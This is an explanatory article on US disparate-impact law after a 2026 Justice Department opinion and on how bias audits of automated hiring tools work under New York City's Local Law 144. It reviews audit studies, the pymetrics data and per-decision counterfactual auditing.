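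In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, whether the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact was constitutional. On June 9 the office concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that it was not.

The argument is that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group, and that employers who fear liability for such gaps will be tempted to adjust their decisions by race. On this view, the Constitution doesn't allow the government to pressure them to do so. The opinion therefore reads Title VII more narrowly, as a means of detecting practices that are likely to be intentionally discriminatory. It relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act similarly.

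Morris and Dunleavy also regard gaps as normal, but the Guidelines did not require employers to defend every one. According to the opinion, an employer still can't know which gaps it has until it analyzes its results by race, and that analysis itself brings race into its decisions.

Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, found that white candidates had done better, and discarded the results for fear of a disparate impact suit. The case shows that the pressure is real. But the Supreme Court ruled against the city, because an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable before it discards results for that reason. So employers already ran a legal risk if they changed results because of a disparity.

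To keep disparate impact claims within the Constitution, the Office of Legal Counsel sets three limits, which together would make them much harder to win:

- **Cause.** The plaintiff must identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, from the first filing onward.
- **Justification.** An employer need only show that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements are presumed to be related to the job.
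- **Alternatives.** The plaintiff must prove that another practice would have less impact and work equally well, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the plaintiff loses.

The second limit would change the most. The Guidelines call for an employer to document up to 34 "essential" items for a single type of validation study, by the opinion's count. Under the opinion's reading, an employer could usually rely on the presumption instead. That reading is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the employer to demonstrate that the practice is job related. A diploma requirement was also one of the practices the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*.

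The limit on alternatives has a similar weakness. The opinion takes the phrase "equally effective" from *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, a 1989 decision, but in 1991 Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. The government can reply by pointing out that four justices used the phrase in an earlier opinion. It also has some support from a 2015 housing case, in which the Court warned that disparate impact liability without adequate limits could lead to quotas.

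A group of former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, responded on July 1. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Husch Blackwell, summarizes their argument. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has barred practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, and that this wording doesn't mention motive. They also say that the opinion offers no evidence that the established rules push employers into race-based decisions, and that it relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. They consider *Callais* a poor guide because it concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing congressional districts.

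### What has changed, and what hasn't

Several agencies have acted on the new policy. On June 30 the EEOC rescinded its roughly 40-year-old guidance on voluntary affirmative action. In July, OPM, the federal personnel office, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own regulations. Federal agencies must still use hiring methods that are job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. OPM's change took effect on July 31 and has limited practical impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

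The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal went to the White House for review in October 2026. That review does not appear to be complete. The same month, the EEOC voted to rescind separate guidance on arrest and conviction records.

None of this amends Title VII. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the EEOC could not treat its guidance on criminal records as binding on Texas, because the agency had no authority to make substantive rules under Title VII. As Tonowski explains, the court did not stop the government from enforcing the statute itself.

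The Justice Department announced that its opinion would let businesses use aptitude tests and background checks without fear of violating Title VII merely because groups' results differ. But courts don't have to follow the opinion. The law firm Husch Blackwell advises employers to keep to the established rules, because private plaintiffs can still sue and states and cities can enforce their own laws, some of them stricter. A job applicant normally has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but can sue without the agency's support.

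The risk has therefore fallen, but unevenly. An employer is much less likely to face a federal investigation over a neutral test. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but they have to find the money and data for a large case themselves. They may also have less public information. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that the EEOC has proposed to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workforces. Employers who are sued will probably use the Justice Department's arguments, and if the Supreme Court accepts those arguments, the risk from neutral practices will fall much further.

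### The same numbers as evidence of intent

Statistics can also still support a claim that an employer had a "pattern or practice" of intentional discrimination, as the Office of Legal Counsel accepts. The Supreme Court approved this use in 1977 in *Teamsters v. United States*, where workers' accounts of their own experiences backed up the figures.

The reasoning works by ruling out other explanations. In one of OFCCP's examples, one racial group makes up half of the qualified applicants for a position but 95% of the people in it. If the employer had filled 100 such jobs without regard to race, about 50 would have gone to that group, with a standard deviation of 5. The actual figure of 95 is nine standard deviations higher, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If experience, location and other neutral factors can't explain the gap either, deliberate preference becomes the most likely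 cause.

An innocent explanation for a gap can therefore help the employer in one kind of case and hurt it in another. Suppose the company with 2,000 applicants proves that women's lower hiring rate came entirely from their scores on a written test. If the women allege intentional discrimination, this is a good defense because it shows a reason other than sex. If they allege disparate impact, the company has identified the practice that caused the gap and has to justify the test.

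## How are these methods used to audit automated hiring tools?

Eric Dunleavy told Ruland that employers can check AI-based selection tools for adverse impact "just like traditional selection tools". Dunleavy thinks most of the issues in *Adverse Impact Analysis* also apply to AI-based tools, though new technologies may raise others, which Ruland's article doesn't name.

The same arithmetic applies to automated hiring tools. Software that screens résumés divides applicants into those who advance and those who don't, so it produces the same 2×2 table as a written test. But Dunleavy has a commercial interest in this view as a vice president at DCI Consulting, which sells *Bias Audits of Automated Employment Decision Tools*. A bias audit checks an automated hiring tool for differences in outcomes between groups. Since 2023, New York City has required one every year from employers that rely heavily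 on such tools.

### New York City's Local Law 144

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion, but only if they "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, reads that phrase narrowly to mean that an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore covers an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, but not one that weights all three equally.

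The law applies to screening at any stage after a person has applied. Like the Uniform Guidelines, it does not cover recruitment, such as searching a résumé database for people to invite to apply.

An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop or use it, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. A vendor may commission one audit for many clients, but each employer remains responsible for ensuring that the audit is done. The city doesn't approve auditors or require any qualifications.

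If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The auditor does this separately for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses a "scoring rate" instead, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. In one of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". About 54% of the men and 45% of the women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

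The employer must post the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios on its website, and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. But the law doesn't require an employer to act on the results. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has complied with Local Law 144, although it may have broken other discrimination laws.

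### How the city's rule compares with the book

The rule doesn't require a significance test. The phrase "statistically significant bias audit" appears only in the conditions for using test data instead of records from the tool's actual use, and DCWP hasn't set a standard for what qualifies. The phrase also misuses the term, because significance is a property of a difference between groups, and an audit with plenty of data may find no significant difference. The city probably means that the auditor needs enough data to detect one.

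The city's example of a résumé-screening audit shows why a statistical test would help. The example has no z-values, but its counts are enough to calculate them.

| Group | Advanced | Impact ratio | z, compared with white men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 215 of 412 (52.2%) | 1.00 | – |
| Black men | 95 of 226 (42.0%) | 0.81 | 2.45 |
| Native American women | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Black men pass the four-fifths rule, but chance alone would produce a gap in selection rates as large as theirs only about 1.4% of the time. Native American women fail the rule, but their impact ratio would have been 0.90 if one more of them had advanced.

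The rule lets an auditor omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the auditor must explain the omission and still report the group's size and rate. This exception would remove the unreliable ratio for the 17 women. But a percentage is the wrong kind of threshold, because the reliability of a rate depends mainly on the number of people in the group. In a pool of 100,000, an auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is more than enough people for a significance test. The culture-fit example has only 168 applicants, so a group of four stays in. Three of the four score above the median, which ties the group for the highest rate, the one used to judge every other group.

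Fred Oswald, who co-wrote the book's chapter on practical significance, raised several of these problems while the city was drafting the rule. In a September 2022 comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), Oswald cited the chapter and warned that the four-fifths rule can flag a tiny gap and pass a large one. The city kept the impact ratio as its only required measure of disparity.

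In a second letter in January 2023, Oswald objected that the audits would report ratios from small samples without confidence intervals, and called the scoring rate "unorthodox" and at best indirect. The scoring rate is a poor guide when an employer wants only the top few applicants. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women take an assessment and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio for scoring is 1.00. But if the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers and 16 are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

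Oswald also objected to pooled data. An auditor may combine records from several employers, even if they used the tool for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Oswald called the result a "gross aggregate" that would average away differences between employers. A Mantel–Haenszel test by employer and job would at least avoid the errors that come from simply adding the records together. The city's requirements are a minimum, so an auditor could add this test but doesn't have to.

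DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, written about a year into enforcement, cites the book's eighth chapter and warns that careless pooling can hide real disparities or create false ones. It also cautions employers that anyone can run a significance test on the published counts, and that the result will routinely be significant in a large pooled sample. An employer that then objects to the pooling will have to explain why it published the pooled figures.

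DCI concludes that employers should choose auditors with experience of adverse impact analysis, such as its own I-O psychologists. It adds that expertise in AI "has no meaningful relevance to NYC bias audits". This claim is self-serving but fair, since the audit consists of counting people and dividing.

### What the published audits found

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organizations. These covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Not all such software falls under the law, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does.

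At least one impact ratio fell below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios involved race, or race and sex together, and none compared men with women alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

The 53% figure is less alarming than it sounds because an audit has many chances to produce a low ratio. Suppose a tool gives every applicant the same 50% chance of advancing, and an audit covers 14 combinations of sex and race with 50 people in each. The group with the highest rate would typically reach about 62% by luck. Four-fifths of that is just under 50%, so about half of the other groups would have ratios below 0.80. An earlier study cited by Gerchick and colleagues examined 13 audit reports and found that 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.80. Both results can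 be true because one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%.

Passing ratios are also unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The city doesn't let auditors guess these from names or other data. Gerchick and colleagues therefore asked how far the missing people could change each result. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

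s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Both figures assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower one assumes that none of them advanced, and the higher one that all of them did.

For example, suppose that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, an impact ratio of 0.90, and that the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45/120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would drop to 0.75. If all 20 were women who advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.08. In the audits that reported how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80 under the worst-case assumption about those people.

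Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, ten of the 20 would then be women, and even if none of them advanced, the ratio would be 0.82. Neither percentage estimates how many tools really fail, but many of the published passing results could change if the missing applicants were counted.

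Some audits had more basic faults. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit doesn't measure how the tool treats real people. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

DCI Consulting produced 20% of the reports, as many as any other auditor. Gerchick and colleagues found several cases in which identical results appeared more than once, sometimes in different employers' reports. All of these cases were in DCI's audits, and most concerned tools from the vendor HireVue. The researchers couldn't establish the cause. One possibility is that the audits pooled data from several employers, which the law allows, but a reader of one employer's report couldn't tell how much of the data came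 from that employer.

### Separate results for 1,746 positions

Researchers can seldom examine the data behind pooled figures because vendors keep it private. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4.2 million applications from the vendor pymetrics. About 3.4 million people submitted them between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

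Applicants to these employers played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role, then used it to choose which applicants to recommend. On average, it recommended 58% of the applicants for a position. Employers typically rejected the rest.

In the pooled results, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, for Black applicants compared with white applicants, is 0.90, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. The gap between these two groups is still highly statistically significant, as DCI's warning about large samples would predict.

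Bommasani and colleagues then analyzed each position separately. They counted a disparity as adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and a two-sample z-test gave a z-statistic of at least 1.96. Requiring both is stricter than using either test alone. It excludes trivial gaps in large pools and most gaps due to chance in small ones, but also disparities such as the one for Black men in the city's example.

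Hundreds of z-tests will still produce some false alarms, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets stricter limits for the smaller ones. With 772 tests, the limit is 5%/772, or about 0.0065%, for the smallest p-value, twice that for the second, and so on. The analyst finds the largest p-value that meets its limit and counts it and every smaller one as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of the significant results should then be false alarms.

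| Group | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction removes nearly all the findings for Hispanic applicants, but more than half of those for Black and Asian applicants remain. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against their group. If these applications had been recommended at the highest group's rate, about 11,500 more from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

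An audit that merged all the positions, as the city's example appears to do, would have missed this. Even grouping positions by type of occupation hid almost all of it. The result strongly supports the book's advice on aggregation, and is more striking because pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model before using it.

About 60% of the study's applicants didn't report their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 did. They think this made them undercount adverse impact, but applicants who withhold their race may differ from those who give it. Other vendors' tools may also behave differently, especially those that read résumés.

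The data also showed that 4% of people who applied to ten positions weren't recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. An audit of one employer can't detect this problem. Applicants could normally play the games only once in 330 days, so different employers used the same results. This may be one of the new aspects Dunleavy had in mind, since a traditional interviewer screens applicants for one company rather than 156.

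### Enforcement and other states' rules

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 in the law's first two years. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

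DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt, 2026) reports that the agency fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and review audits more thoroughly. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. That is a serious omission, because applicants can't easily complain about a tool the employer never disclosed.

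Other states have mostly chosen different approaches. California's rules on automated hiring took effect in October 2025 and require extra record-keeping, according to the National Industry Liaison Group's *AI in HR* (2025). Texas requires proof of intent, so a disparity alone isn't enough to show a violation. New Jersey applies its existing discrimination law to algorithms. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Colorado passed a broader law, but in April 2026 DCI Consulting reported that a working group set up by the governor had drafted a replacement. Connecticut also has a new AI law that affects employers.

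### Does a passing ratio settle the legal question?

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists treat one part of a legal process as the whole. Popular software for testing AI fairness calculates a ratio, labels it "disparate impact" and compares it with 0.80. A court would also ask which population is the right comparison, which statistical test suits the facts, whether the employer can justify the practice, and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Watkins and colleagues conclude that passing or failing the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

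They also show that the federal rule compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, while the software's version compares a minority with the majority. Suppose a tool advances 60% of Asian applicants and 40% of white applicants, who are the majority. Under the federal rule, the white applicants' ratio is 0.67, which indicates adverse impact. The software's version divides the other way, gets 1.5 and reports no problem.

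The book's distinctions answer much of this objection. Morris and Dunleavy separate adverse impact, the statistic, from disparate impact, the legal theory. The book also treats which applicants to include, statistical significance and practical significance as separate questions. A reader who follows it wouldn't take an impact ratio of 0.85 as proof that a tool is lawful.

But the people who write and read bias audits may not make these distinctions. Local Law 144 requires auditors to assess a tool's "disparate impact", but the city's rule requires only rates and ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared that tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. A vendor said its audit ensured that its screening features were free of any bias.

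Applying the book's distinctions also doesn't identify an alternative to a tool with adverse impact. This matters more for software than for a written exam, because a developer can often train several versions of a model and compare them. The ratio can show which version has the smallest disparity, but someone still has to build the versions and check how well each works. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built less discriminatory models, because they had no access to the development process.

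### Single decisions and validity

A ratio describes a group, so it can't be used to determine whether the tool treated a particular rejected applicant unfairly. If 40% of women and 50% of men advance, some of the rejected women would have been rejected under any system. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a method that examines one decision at a time. The auditor changes an applicant's protected characteristics, and any close proxies for them, to those of the advantaged group, then runs the tool again.

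Suppose the pass mark is 70 and a woman scores 66. If she would score 72 with a man's characteristics, the method flags the decision because the change turns a fail into a pass. If another woman scores 40 and would score 46 with a man's characteristics, the gap is also six points, but she would fail either way, so the method records the difference without flagging the decision.

Barach tested this method on public data about incomes and criminal reoffending, not real hiring decisions. In the income data, reviewing the 5% of decisions the method ranked highest found 55% of the people the model had harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership. These figures are less impressive than they sound because Barach defines harm as a rejection that the re-scoring would reverse, so the test measures the method against its own definition.

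The method also requires someone to decide which features are legitimate. In the income data, Barach treats education as a qualification. If an auditor did the same with the diploma requirement in *Griggs*, changing an applicant's race would not change the result, and the auditor would find no bias in a rule that the Supreme Court struck down for its effect on Black workers. A group ratio would show that disparity. The counterfactual audit is better suited to finding tools that use race or sex, directly or through a close substitute.

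Neither kind of audit measures how well a tool chooses employees. Liz O'Sullivan of Parity, an auditing company, told the city that a tool that rejects everyone would treat all groups equally and still be useless. A tool that picked people at random would also have an impact ratio close to 1 in a large pool, and a tool with a ratio of 0.70 might predict job performance well. The pymetrics models learned to recognize applicants who played the games like a client's current employees, but finding out whether such applicants do the job better would require a validation study.
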